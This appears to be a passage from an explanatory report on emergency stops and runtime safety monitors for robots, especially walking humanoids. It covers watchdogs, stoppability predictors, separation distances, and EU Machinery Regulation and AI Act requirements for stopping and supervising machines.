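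Ding and colleagues tested a watchdog on their humanoid by breaking the connection in four ways, including switching off the wireless access point and disconnecting an antenna. They ran three trials of each, and the robot reached a balanced stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. This is a good sign, but a watchdog that fails one time in five could still succeed in all twelve trials.

### Leaving the permitted area

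A designer can also limit where a robot may go. For an arm on a fixed base, this is a position limit. A mobile robot has to estimate its position from satellite signals, a map or markers on the floor, and the limit fails if the estimate is wrong. The controller therefore has to trigger the stop well before the robot reaches the boundary. If the estimate may be off by half a metre and the robot needs a metre to stop, the controller should trigger the stop at least 1.5 metres from the boundary.

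An electronic boundary can be accurate and still include an unsuitable place. Bu and colleagues temporarily moved their bins to a triangular traffic island. It was an open plaza like their other sites, but it had a subway entrance in the middle and pharmacies nearby, and people crossed it along routes that no map showed. Many complained, and some said the bins put people at risk. An electronic boundary would have kept the bins off the island only if somebody had already recognised that it was unsuitable.

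### Bad weather and failed sensors

Dirt on a light curtain blocks a beam, which stops the robot. A laser scanner, however, detects people by the light they reflect, so a dirty or failed scanner may receive no reflections and register the floor as empty. Designers can therefore have the robot stop if the scanner no longer detects something that should always be there, such as a wall.

Weather makes this harder because it degrades sensors gradually. Rain can produce false reflections close to the robot and shorten the distance at which its sensors can detect a person. A rainfall limit is a crude way to handle this because the same rain may affect two sensors very differently. It is usually better to estimate how far the sensors can still detect a person and lower the speed until the robot can stop within that distance. If the robot would have to move too slowly to be useful, it has left its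 design limits and should stop, although stopping a car in traffic can itself be dangerous.

The software on Kim and colleagues' soldering robot calculates the average brightness of each camera image and stops the robot if the average falls outside the normal range. This catches a dead lamp or a blocked lens. It would probably miss a greasy lens that blurs the picture without darkening it, because the average would hardly change.

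### A scene unlike the training data

Many newer robots choose their movements with software trained on examples. *Physical AI* notes that a skill learned under one set of conditions may fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body changes, and that several of these may change at once. The software may still produce a movement then, with no sign that it is a poor guess.

A *runtime monitor* is a separate program that checks the robot's inputs or behaviour during operation. One common type measures how unfamiliar an image is, and Kim and colleagues use it to check whether somebody has loaded the right cables:

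1. Engineers collect images of the cable holder with every cable correctly in place.
2. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images produce similar lists, and the monitor stores the lists.
3. During production, the monitor converts each new image in the same way and finds the closest stored list.
4. If even the closest one differs by more than a set threshold, the robot stops and a worker checks the holder.

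Lowering the threshold catches more problems but causes more nuisance stops. No threshold avoids both missed problems and nuisance stops unless every harmless image is closer to the stored images than every problematic one, which is unlikely in a busy place.

A deeper problem is that a scene can look unfamiliar without being dangerous, as when a worker wears a new orange glove. A dangerous scene can also look almost the same as the stored images, for example when a worker in the usual glove has a hand five centimetres too close.

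### Why nobody can monitor an unwritten assumption

In its main factory run, the soldering robot made 108 motors in just over five hours. Production paused twice because the operator had forgotten to load cables. The robot could not check for them because its designers had not planned for an empty holder, and the cable monitor was added later.

Two of the 324 soldering operations failed for a similar reason. The cable caught on the edge of its hole, bent, and then snapped in and vibrated. It was fully inserted for a moment, so the software registered success and ended the step, but the cable then settled partly out of the hole. The designers had assumed that an inserted cable would stay in. They have since required the success signal to last half a second.

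Both checks are easy to build, but the engineers needed to know about the problem first. A monitor can check an assumption only after somebody has decided what to measure and what limit to set. Listing assumptions before deployment helps, and so does having someone outside the design team look for missing ones, but neither can show that the list is complete.

A time limit can catch some of the remaining problems, including ones nobody foresaw, if they slow the robot down. If the soldering robot can't insert a cable within a set time, it throws the cable away and takes another, whatever caused the delay. A time limit doesn't help when a failure does immediate damage, such as when the gripper closes on a hand.

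### How often monitors miss a problem or raise a false alarm

After the factory run, Kim and colleagues built monitors for eight kinds of production problem and tested each in 60 trials, some normal and some with a deliberately created problem. Five monitors scored 100%. The monitor for foreign objects scored 98.3%, the one for cables 96.7%, and the one for failed solder joints 78%.

These figures each combine normal and faulty trials into a single rate, so they don't show how many errors were missed problems and how many were false alarms. The foreign-object monitor made one error in 60 trials. If that was a false alarm, a similar rate would cause at least three false alarms in an eight-hour shift of about 180 motors, although no foreign object turned up during the factory run. If the error was a missed object, workers might never find out about it. Even with no errors in 60 trials, the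 true error rate could be almost 5%.

The foreign-object monitor is a general-purpose model that takes images and written instructions. Engineers reduce false alarms by listing things to ignore in the instructions, such as glare and motors cut off by the edge of the picture, but each exception could also make the monitor miss a real problem. To save time, the check runs while the robot is waiting to unload a finished motor, so it can miss an object that arrives just before the next grasp.

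The tests covered only problems that the team had anticipated, most of which threatened the product rather than the workers. Kim and colleagues still want people to inspect the finished motors every 12 to 15 minutes, partly to catch unforeseen problems. Ding and colleagues leave the rate of nuisance stops in their humanoid cell to a follow-up study. Neither 2026 study therefore establishes how often a monitor would miss an unfamiliar danger or stop the robot unnecessarily. Engineers have also built monitors that predict whether a walking humanoid can still stop without falling, and some robots ask a person for help when they are unsure. Both approaches have problems too.

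### What nuisance stops cost

Kim and colleagues estimated how much different stop rules slow a robot's work. They recorded the scanner data and the robot's movements while it made 10 motors with workers nearby, then replayed the recordings under each rule. They compared the results with those for a robot that never slowed or stopped for anyone.

| Rule | Added production time |
|---|---|
| Stop if the scanner detects anything within 0.2 m of the table | 23% |
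| Stop zones around each part of the arm that grow with its speed | 11% |
| Neural-network monitor with a slow-down zone and a stop zone | 9% |

The robot normally takes 159 seconds per motor. If the percentages held over an eight-hour shift, it would make about 181 motors without stops, 166 with the neural-network monitor and 147 with the fixed margin.

Some of the stops behind the 23% were justified because a person really was close. The neural network may interpret the scanner data better, but part of the gain comes from accepting gentle contact, because its rule lets the robot keep moving slowly where the fixed margin would stop it. Ten motors are a small sample, and a replay can't show how workers would have moved under a different rule. The monitor also has no safety certification, so a factory could not simply substitute it for a certified scanner.

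The larger problem with nuisance stops is that they give people a reason to disable the safeguard. DGUV warns that unwanted crossings of a detection zone create this incentive. In a virtual-reality study of assembly work beside a robot, some people kept extra distance from the zone, while others optimised their routes and accepted crossing it when this reduced their output only slightly. The second group would have much more reason to bypass a scanner if its stops took up a fifth of their shift.

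A strict margin can therefore protect people less than a moderate one that they leave switched on. The zone still needs to cover at least the separation distance, because otherwise the arm may not stop in time. DGUV recommends shaping the zone to fit the hazard closely, with no corners sticking out into the path people naturally take. Its study found that floor markings combined with warning areas helped prevent crossings.

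Letting the robot restart automatically also makes each stop less disruptive. The soldering robot restarts when the worker leaves, whereas the humanoid cell requires a manual reset every time. Automatic restart is reasonable if the sensors can detect a person anywhere in the danger zone, but not with a light curtain that people can walk through and stand behind.

### Testing the stop software against a model

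Even when each trigger works, a robot may respond wrongly to several at once. For example, an arm might resume because one danger has passed while another remains. Some robots therefore have a program, which engineers call a safety supervisor, that decides when to stop, slow down or resume.

Gleirscher and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, propose generating the safety supervisor program automatically and then testing it exhaustively. Their example is a welding cell that a worker shares with a robot. Dangerous situations include the worker standing near the active welder, and the worker and robot using the workbench at the same time.

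The engineers first write a *world model*, which lists what the worker, the robot and the welder can each do in every situation and how likely the chance events are. In the next step, called *synthesis*, a computer searches the model for a set of decisions that keeps the probability of an accident below a chosen bound. It can pick the acceptable set that interrupts production least.

The computer then translates the chosen decisions into the program that will run on the robot and into a much simpler reference chart of states, with the correct response to each event. In the welding cell, each of three hazards can be inactive, active or under control, so there are at most 27 combinations.

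A finite set of tests can check the program exhaustively, even though a sensor can report infinitely many distances. The program reacts only to whether certain conditions hold, such as the worker being near the welder while it is on. Readings that make the same conditions true form a group and should produce the same response, so one example from each group is enough. The tests bring the program into every state, try every group of inputs there, and check both the response and the state that follows.

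If the program passes all the tests, its externally observable behaviour matches the reference exactly. Passing amounts to a proof of this, provided that the program has the same number of states as the reference and checks the same conditions, both of which engineers can verify by analysing the source code. Engineers also deliberately add errors to the program to make sure the tests catch them.

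This is much stronger evidence than 60 successful trials, but only about whether the program matches the model. Gleirscher and Peleska assume that someone has already validated the model. If the model includes a 1% chance that the worker steps in during a weld, and the true figure is 5%, the real accident risk could be about five times the calculated one, and the program would still pass every test. If the model contains only one worker, no test includes a second, and the robot may resume when the first worker leaves, even if a second is still inside. More tests would not reveal this omission. Someone would have to watch the actual cell long enough to see a second worker enter.

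## What if cutting the power is itself dangerous?

A factory arm can stay in place when its power is cut, but a walking humanoid falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button. The humanoid stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance.

### Why a walking humanoid cannot just switch off

A humanoid's feet cover a small patch of floor, and its weight sits high above them. During a step, its weight moves beyond the standing foot, and the other foot has to land in time to keep the robot from falling. If the power is cut mid-step, that foot doesn't land in time and the knees give way. Brakes on every joint would keep the knees from buckling, but a robot that froze mid-step would still tip over.

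A humanoid robot that loses power can fall over and crush someone, Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warns in the business newspaper Mint. Mint reports that some humanoids now weigh almost 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). An 80-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor would release about 700 joules in a fall. Kim and colleagues allowed 1.6 joules for a blow to the chest from their soldering arm. Only part of the 700 joules would go into a person under the robot, but even 1% would be more than four times that limit.

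Machine-safety standards generally assume that a machine without power is harmless, and cutting the power is the obvious response when a robot arm's computer fails. But a humanoid's safe state is a balanced stand, which needs power, sensors and working software. If its computer fails, cutting the power makes the robot fall, and leaving the power on keeps a faulty computer in control of a heavy machine. Ding and colleagues call this problem the *fail-passive gap*.

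A drone in flight has the same problem, because it falls as soon as its rotors stop. In an emergency it therefore has to land or, if it is high enough and carries a parachute, deploy it. A surgical robot's brakes can keep its arms still without power, but if it is holding tissue, a rigid instrument may tear the tissue when the patient moves, and letting go may cause bleeding. A standing humanoid can fall when it loses power, as a drone does, but it only has to sit down to reach a position that needs no power.

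### A certified stop chain with an uncertified last link

Ding and colleagues at Siemens wanted to find out how much of a humanoid's stop the existing standards can cover. They put a G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres, where it carries a one-inch cube between two stations along a conveyor. The conveyor closes off most of the cell, and a light curtain guards the open side. The curtain and an emergency stop button are connected to a safety controller, and all three are certified parts that a factory could buy today.

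In an ordinary cell, the controller would now open two contactors, but this cell has none. Instead, the controller sends a stop message by radio to a program on the robot's own computer, and the program commands Unitree's walking software to bring the robot to a balanced stand. The computer has no safety rating, and nobody has established how often the walking software fails dangerously or what share of its own faults it would detect.

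Engineers can calculate a failure rate for the certified parts, which cover everything up to the moment the message leaves the controller. The uncertified part must therefore lie between the far end of the radio link and the robot's feet. In the Siemens example, the two contactors contribute about one dangerous failure in 690 million hours. The humanoid has no equivalent figure, so a failure rate for the whole chain can't be calculated, and Ding and colleagues do not claim a performance level for it.

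The paper tentatively compares the humanoid's stop to category 1. Category 2, which leaves the power on after a stop, seems a better fit, at least while the robot is standing, because the motors stay on to keep it upright. Anyone who then approaches the robot is near live motors that the same uncertified software still controls.

The robot also has a laser scanner that stops it in front of obstacles, but Ding and colleagues leave this out of the safety argument because its reliability is also unknown. Researchers have studied certification less than physical safety. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that most focused on physical safety and fewer on standards.

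### How far away a person has to be

The time from a person breaking a beam to the G1 standing still has six parts:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller processes it | 15–40 ms |
| Radio message reaches the robot | 30–39 ms normally, up to 192 ms before the watchdog acts |
| Program on the robot handles the message | 5–20 ms |
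| Robot reaches a balanced stand | 300–1,000 ms |

With a normal radio delay, the slowest values add up to about 1.1 seconds, the worst case Ding and colleagues give. With the full 192-millisecond delay, they add up to about 1.27 seconds. At walking speed, these times require separations of about 1.8 and 2.0 metres, before the ISO 13855 allowance for a reaching arm. The larger distance should apply because the watchdog permits the longer delay.

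The robot's own movement takes up most of this time. Shortening the radio limit to 39 milliseconds would save 25 centimetres, while halving the slowest stop would save 80 centimetres.

Two metres is more than the width of the workspace, so if the curtain stood at the edge of a long side, no point inside would be far enough away. The curtain has to stand further out, or the robot has to stay further back from it. The G1 can also walk towards the curtain while a person approaches from the other side. At half a metre per second, this could add about 60 centimetres to the distance needed. For this reason, Ding and colleagues limit where the robot goes and how fast it walks. The calculation also assumes that the robot stays on its feet, but a robot that topples can hit anyone within roughly its own height.

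The physical stop trials have so far tested only a lost connection. In Ding and colleagues' twelve trials, the G1 reached a balanced stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and never fell.

They consider these times consistent with their budget, but the slowest is slightly over it. The 192-millisecond limit, 20 milliseconds of handling and a one-second stop add up to 1.21 seconds. If the robot can take 1.3 seconds to stop after the link breaks, the full chain from the light curtain could take about 1.36 seconds, and the separation would rise to about 2.2 metres. The difference is small, but it appeared within twelve trials, so a longer series would probably include slower stops.

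Ding and colleagues also plan trials in which someone crosses the light curtain or presses the button while the robot is walking or handling the cube. They have not yet reported results from these trials, although the cell's main purpose is to stop the robot for a person. The robot's response should be much the same whether a message or a lost link triggers the stop.

### Stopping on one foot

A humanoid with both feet on the floor has a fairly large area over which to keep its weight, and it can slow down quickly. If the stop comes while one leg is swinging, the robot generally has to finish the step first and put its foot near the *capture point*, the place on the floor where a step lets it come to rest.

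In the simplest model of walking, the capture point lies ahead of the robot's centre of mass by a distance of

d = v × √(h / g)

where v is the forward speed, h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A small humanoid with its centre of mass at 0.7 metres would have to step about 13 centimetres ahead at half a metre per second, and about 27 centimetres at one metre per second. If a box or somebody's foot is in that spot, the robot may need several more steps to stop.

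Designers therefore have to calculate the separation distance from the slowest stop that begins with the robot on one foot, since a person may press the button while only one foot is on the ground. They also can't shorten the stop simply by braking harder, which ends the danger sooner on a fixed arm but can make a humanoid fall over.

Nuisance stops are also worse on a humanoid, because each one carries some risk of a fall. Ding and colleagues suggest limiting how often stops occur, keeping the walking speed within what the balance software can recover from, and adding physical protection against falls. The last two suggestions seem sound. Limiting how often stops occur is fine for automatic stops whose limits are too strict, but it would be a bad rule for the red button, which people should press without worrying whether the robot will fall.

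### Predicting whether a stop will work

If a stop succeeds from some positions and fails from others, it would help to know which kind the robot is in. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict this for a G1. Their team comes from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens. They define the quantity to predict as follows:

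V(x) = the probability that a stop which begins in state x brings the robot to its final stance within a time limit, with no fall, forbidden collision or joint-limit violation on the way

The state x describes the robot's position and motion at that instant. The final stance is upright, with both feet planted and the arms in a preset posture. V depends on the stop program as well as the state, so a better program could make the same state safer. A state counts as stoppable if V is at least a chosen threshold.

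Nobody can calculate V exactly for a machine with 29 joints, and measuring it on a real robot would mean making it fall many times. Sun and colleagues use simulated stops instead:

1. The robot performs its task, which is to take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another area and put it down. The engineers record its state throughout. On the real robot, an augmented-reality headset overlays virtual surroundings, so the robot can "collide" with something without damage.
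2. They copy a recorded state into a simulator and trigger the stop program there.
3. They label the state safe if the simulated robot reaches its final stance, and unsafe if it falls or hits something.
4. The network learns to predict the label from the state. Since similar states sometimes end well and sometimes badly, the best possible prediction is the probability of a safe stop.
5. The engineers find out where the network makes its largest errors, simulate more stops there and train it again.

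The last step reduces the number of simulated stops. In one simulation test, 7,339 stops were enough with this step to classify 87.9% of unsafe states correctly, while spreading stops evenly over the runs took 12,564 stops to reach 89.2%.

When the engineers sampled moments evenly from the real robot's runs, about 35% were unsafe, meaning the stop program would have failed if triggered then. In the simulated task, the usual cause was a collision during picking or placing. The robot's feet stood still, but its arms hit something while moving to the preset posture because the stop program doesn't account for the surroundings. The accuracy figures therefore probably reflect arm collisions much more than falls. Arm collisions should also be easier to fix than falls, for instance by having the arms first retrace their path.

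Sun and colleagues then tested the monitor on five runs of the real robot excluded from the training data. It correctly classified 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones. The states came from the real robot, but the simulator determined whether each stop would have worked, and the monitor did not trigger any stops.

At those rates, if 35% of states are unsafe, then out of 1,000 states the monitor would miss 21 of the 350 unsafe ones and raise a false alarm in 195 of the 650 safe ones. If every alarm stopped the robot, it would rarely finish its task. A network trained on evenly spaced stops from the same number of runs detected 93.3% of unsafe states and recognised 77.3% of safe ones. It needed 6,820 simulated stops instead of 4,099, but extra simulation is less of a burden than interruptions in a factory, so the evenly trained network may be the better choice.

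### The price of missing fewer unsafe states

Engineers can make the monitor more cautious by changing its threshold. Sun and colleagues report this trade-off in simulation:

| Threshold | Safe states classified correctly | Unsafe states classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 62.05% | 99.38% |
| 0.49 | 78.56% | 98.44% |
| 0.51 | 88.32% | 96.46% |
| 0.53 | 93.58% | 94.05% |
| 0.55 | 96.82% | 89.14% |
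| 0.57 | 98.86% | 81.52% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.53 to 0.47 reduces missed unsafe states from about 6% to 0.6%, but raises false alarms from about 6% to 38% of safe states. Since a lower threshold flags more states, it appears to be a limit on predicted risk here, whereas in the definition of V it is a minimum probability of success.

More than a third of the safe states have scores between 0.47 and 0.57, so a small drift in the scores could change the monitor's behaviour a lot. Sun and colleagues varied the simulated robot and its surroundings to see what would make a trained monitor less accurate. Changes to the motors and joints made little difference, but a grippier floor reduced accuracy on unsafe states from 88.8% to 74.7%. The robot's feet would normally slide a little during a hard stop, but on this floor they caught, and the robot tipped over their edges. The training data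 contained few such falls. A company that moved its robot onto rubber matting would need to test the monitor again.

The monitor must also raise the alarm while a stop still works. If it triggers a stop only after the robot has entered an unsafe state, the stop will probably fail. The percentages don't measure how much warning the monitor gives. Sun and colleagues leave connecting the monitor to the robot's controls for future work. They also suggest a separate recovery program that would first steer the robot back to a state from which it can stop.

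### Does 99% accuracy meet an industrial safety level?

Detecting over 99% of unsafe states does not satisfy the requirements of *safety integrity level* (SIL) 2, although Sun and colleagues argue that it does. SILs run from 1 to 4 and are an alternative to performance levels, with SIL 2 roughly equivalent to level d.

The standard behind these levels, IEC 61508, measures failure in two ways. For a function that rarely has to act, such as a valve that shuts down a chemical plant, SIL 2 requires it to fail in fewer than one in 100 demands. The 99% figure appears to use this measure. For a function that acts often or continuously, SIL 2 requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A monitor that checks the robot's state throughout its work belongs in the second group.

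At its most cautious threshold, the monitor missed 0.62% of unsafe states. If the robot entered an unsafe state once an hour, the monitor would miss one about every 160 hours, roughly 6,000 times the acceptable rate.

The true rate of dangerous failures could be lower, because a miss matters only if the robot has to stop just then, and the monitor may detect the danger a moment later. It could also be higher, because the robot seems to enter unsafe states whenever it picks or places something, probably far more than once an hour. Converting accuracy per state into failures per hour requires knowing how often unsafe states occur and how the errors cluster.

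The monitor has not convincingly met the easier measure either. Sun and colleagues' paper reports 99.73% for the most cautious setting in its text and 99.38% in its table, but both figures come from simulation. On states from the real robot, the monitor missed about one unsafe state in 17. A safety integrity level also covers the hardware, because even a perfect network would fail if the computer running it crashed, and the way engineers developed and checked the system.

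Three Siemens researchers worked on both this paper and the later one on the humanoid cell. In the later paper, Ding and colleagues accept that such a monitor can reduce the risk, but say that it does not by itself provide the failure rate or fault coverage that certification needs. They are right, but an uncertified monitor can still be useful. For example, engineers can use it to find the positions where a stop fails and then improve the stop program.

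### Collapsing, kneeling or rolling

Some robot makers try to make falls less dangerous, and others avoid having their robots stand on two legs near people. They are doing this without waiting for certified balance software or the international humanoid standard that ISO expects to publish by mid-2028.

The German company Neura Robotics makes a two-legged, 176-pound (80-kilogram) robot called 4NE1. If a knee joint stops responding, the robot first tries to recover its balance. If it can't, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building, the company's founder, David Reger, told Mint. This should keep it from toppling across an aisle and hitting people a metre or two away. It would do less to protect a worker crouching at its feet, and collapsing this way may depend on joints that still work.

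Agility Robotics, an American company, took a different approach with an earlier version of its robot Digit. The emergency stop kept the motors powered until the robot could stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes this as a category 1 stop, with the power going off at the end, and adds that the safety controller met performance level d. This only works if the robot ends up in a posture it can hold without power, and the controller's rating doesn't measure how reliably the legs get it there.

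Agility announced a new model, Digit 5, in September 2026. Earlier Digit models had to work behind barriers, but Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that this one is meant to work without them. When its sensors detect a person, it moves aside, stops or sits down, and an independent safety controller oversees the response, according to Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* explains that the robot steps aside or waits when the person is further off and crouches when the person comes very close. In a promotional video described in Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026), it drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

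Sitting down is promising because it could bring the robot close to a fail-passive state. A seated robot has little distance to fall and may need no power to stay put. Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı* reports that Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and can sit with its motors off.

The robot still needs its balance software while it sits down. If sitting takes two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres in that time, so a worker who came round a corner two metres away would reach the robot while it was still moving.

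Agility claims more than its published evidence supports. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility says it has solved the problem of working safely near people. But according to TecnoAndroid, Agility is still building the safety case, and the first customers will get the robot in the first half of 2027.

The company also points to more than 65,000 hours of operation. The earlier robots worked behind barriers, so those hours are little evidence of how safely Digit 5 will behave next to a person. They are also too few to establish a low rate of dangerous failures. Even if none occurred in 65,000 hours, the true rate could be as high as one in about 22,000 hours, at 95% confidence.

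Other makers use wheels instead of legs. Dexmate, a Californian company, puts a robot's long arms on a wheeled base, with the battery and electronics at the bottom to keep its weight low. On a flat floor, a wheeled robot can brake, lose power and stay upright, as the robot built by Lenz and colleagues does when someone cuts its battery. But lifting a heavy item to a high shelf raises the robot's centre of mass, and a slope or a collision could then tip it, so Dexmate's co-founder Yuzhe Qin overstated the case when he told Mint that its robot "will not fall". Cobot, which makes wheeled robots for hospitals and factories, also keeps them to walking speed and gives them a weak grip, so a failed stop would do less damage.

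In most warehouses and factories with level floors, wheels are probably safer than legs until someone can certify a humanoid's emergency stop. Legs are easier to justify on stairs and rough ground. Noble Machines is developing a two-legged robot for places such as mines and construction sites, where it could replace a person near toxic chemicals or heavy machinery. If the robot works there alone, a fall could damage it and perhaps nearby equipment, but wouldn't injure anyone.

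## What do laws and standards require?

A company may be able to sell a humanoid without a certified emergency stop, depending on the country and the customer. In the European Union, the maker must show that a machine is safe before selling it. In the United States, the employer who uses the machine has the main workplace safety duties. Technical standards give much more detail on how to build a stop, but they are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

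### The European rule on emergency stops

Most robots sold in the EU will soon fall under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It places duties on manufacturers, including companies that build machines for their own use, and on importers and distributors. It entered into force in July 2023, but its requirements for machines apply from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Shops may keep selling machines that reached the market before that date. Heute's *Mähroboter*, an Austrian news article about robot lawnmowers, adds that the new rules don't affect mowers already in use.

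Every machine under the regulation needs at least one emergency stop device, unless the machine is portable and held or guided by hand, or an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The second exception applies when the device would neither shorten the stopping time nor make possible the special measures needed to deal with the danger.

The emergency stop device must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Where necessary, it must also trigger protective movements or allow people to trigger them, which could include opening a gripper that has closed on a hand. It must work in every operating mode and may be used only as a backup to other safeguards. ISO's emergency-stop standard specifies the button's colour, height and wiring.

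The exceptions probably don't apply to humanoids. Cutting a humanoid's power would create an additional risk, but its maker can provide a button that brings it to a balanced stand or makes it sit down, and either would lessen the danger. The clause seems to allow such a slower stop, since it limits how fast a stop can be when a faster one would cause new harm.

Other clauses are harder for a humanoid to meet. The Machinery Regulation requires that a power interruption not lead to a hazardous situation, and that a machine be stable enough not to overturn or fall. A humanoid that walks near people fails both requirements if they are read literally, because a blown fuse can make it fall on someone. However, where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the regulation requires makers only to come as close as possible. A humanoid maker could argue that nobody can yet build a walking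 robot that stays upright when its power fails. An inspector could reply that a wheeled robot does the same job and stays upright. The regulation doesn't settle whether "the state of the art" means the best humanoid or the best machine for the task.

A humanoid also has to rely on an exception for ordinary stops. The energy supply to the motors must normally be off once the machine has stopped, but a maker may leave it on for operational reasons if the robot monitors and maintains its standstill. This is close to a category 2 stop.

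### Which robots fall outside the regulation

The Machinery Regulation excludes motor vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle-approval law, so driverless cars are the largest group of robots outside its scope. It also excludes weapons, machines built specially for military or police purposes, and most aircraft, ships and trains. Machines built specially for research are exempt only for temporary use in laboratories, so a trial like the one with rubbish bins in New York's squares would not be exempt in Europe.

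The regulation also excludes household appliances for domestic use if they come under the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner with a wireless connection is probably excluded, while robot mowers fall under the Machinery Regulation. A humanoid sold to fold laundry is harder to classify, because the regulation does not define "household appliance" and may not have been written with an 80-kilogram walking machine in mind. If a humanoid counted as one, the detailed clauses on emergency stops and supervision would not apply to it, although people at home have less training and fewer protective barriers than factory workers.

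### Mobile robots and their supervisors

The emergency-stop clause does not apply to a machine's travelling function. On a wheeled robot with an arm, it therefore covers the arm's movements but not the driving, which has separate rules on braking and stopping.

The regulation requires a remote-controlled machine to stop automatically if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. The last condition describes a watchdog, and the maker sets its time limit. The rescue robot's limit of 300 milliseconds and the rubbish bins' limit of one second would both fit the wording.

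The Machinery Regulation has further rules for *autonomous mobile machinery*, which performs its essential safety functions without constant input from an operator. Such a machine must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices, or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. The maker must provide both if the risk assessment requires it.

Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must also have a *supervisory function*, which the regulation defines as remote, non-permanent surveillance through a device that receives alerts and can give limited orders. The maker has to build it so that:

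- the supervisor gets a complete and accurate view of how the machine is operating and moving, and whether it is in a safe position;
- it alerts the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations that require intervention;
- the supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state;
- these orders work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and its protective devices are operational;
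- the machine cannot operate while the supervisory function is inactive.

The fourth of these rules makes sense for starting a robot, because nobody should start a machine they can't see, but much less sense for stopping one. Read literally, it would block a remote stop when a camera or scanner fails, which is when the supervisor is most likely to want one. Other clauses reduce this problem by requiring a protective device either to stay fully effective or to give a stop command itself. A sensible maker would have the robot stop by itself when the picture is lost, and would restrict only the start and move commands.

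The robot must also perform its safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor is giving orders. This is sound design because a remote supervisor may not open an alert and understand what it shows in time to prevent a collision.

### Rules for robots that learn

The Machinery Regulation makes some design limits legal requirements. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings in a way that could be hazardous, including while the machine is learning. A control system with "self-evolving behaviour" must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. Heute gives the example of a mower that learns as it works, which must not start mowing the pavement.

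If software makes the safety decisions in such a machine, the machine must be able to record data about those decisions and keep the data for a year. It must also keep a log of interventions and safety-software versions for five years after each upload. Authorities can request these records to check whether the machine complies, so an inspector should be able to find out which version was running when a robot failed to stop. The regulation doesn't require makers to publish the records.

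Whether a safety device needs an outside assessment depends on its type. The maker of a light curtain can generally assess it without an outside body if the device meets recognised European standards. A safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning" always needs an outside assessment. When the component is embedded in a machine, that assessment covers only the component.

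The rule's scope is unclear because the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A monitor that keeps learning in the factory clearly falls under the rule. But engineers often train a neural network once and then freeze it, and a maker could argue that a frozen network no longer evolves. That would be a poor reason to skip the outside assessment, because a frozen network can still miss a person in an unfamiliar pose, and its errors are hard to find by reading the code.

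### The AI Act's stop button

In February 2017, before the Machinery Regulation was adopted, the European Parliament passed a resolution on civil law rules for robots. In an annex, Parliament told designers to build in obvious opt-out mechanisms, or kill switches, consistent with reasonable design objectives. The resolution made recommendations to the European Commission and did not bind robot makers.

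A binding version followed in the AI Act of 2024. Article 14 requires providers of *high-risk* AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and disregard or override its output. They must also be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state, as quoted by DATUREX, a German data-protection consultancy. *Article 14*, a reference page on the law, reports that the article has not changed since its adoption.

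Requiring a "safe state" suits a humanoid better than simply requiring that its power be cut. However, Article 14 covers halting the AI system, and a robot can keep moving after its AI has halted. If someone stopped only the program that chooses the robot's movements, the motor controllers might keep carrying out its last command, as happened with the New York rubbish bins. The safe state therefore has to apply to the whole robot.

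### How the 2026 Omnibus moved robots out of Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act will not directly bind most robot makers, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed when and how the Act applies to machinery. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

The Omnibus delayed the duties for high-risk systems. For a list of sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time.

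The larger change for robots is that AI that is high-risk only because of its role in a machine no longer has to meet Article 14 directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that manufacturers will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Article 14 can still apply directly to a robot used for one of the listed purposes, such as identifying people by their faces in a public square.

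Machines must meet the emergency-stop and supervision clauses already in the Machinery Regulation from January 2027, but the AI-specific requirements may not apply until August 2028, about a year and a half later. This delay affects oversight more than stopping, because a factory robot will need an emergency stop from the first day, while the duty to design for people who may trust the AI too much could come later.

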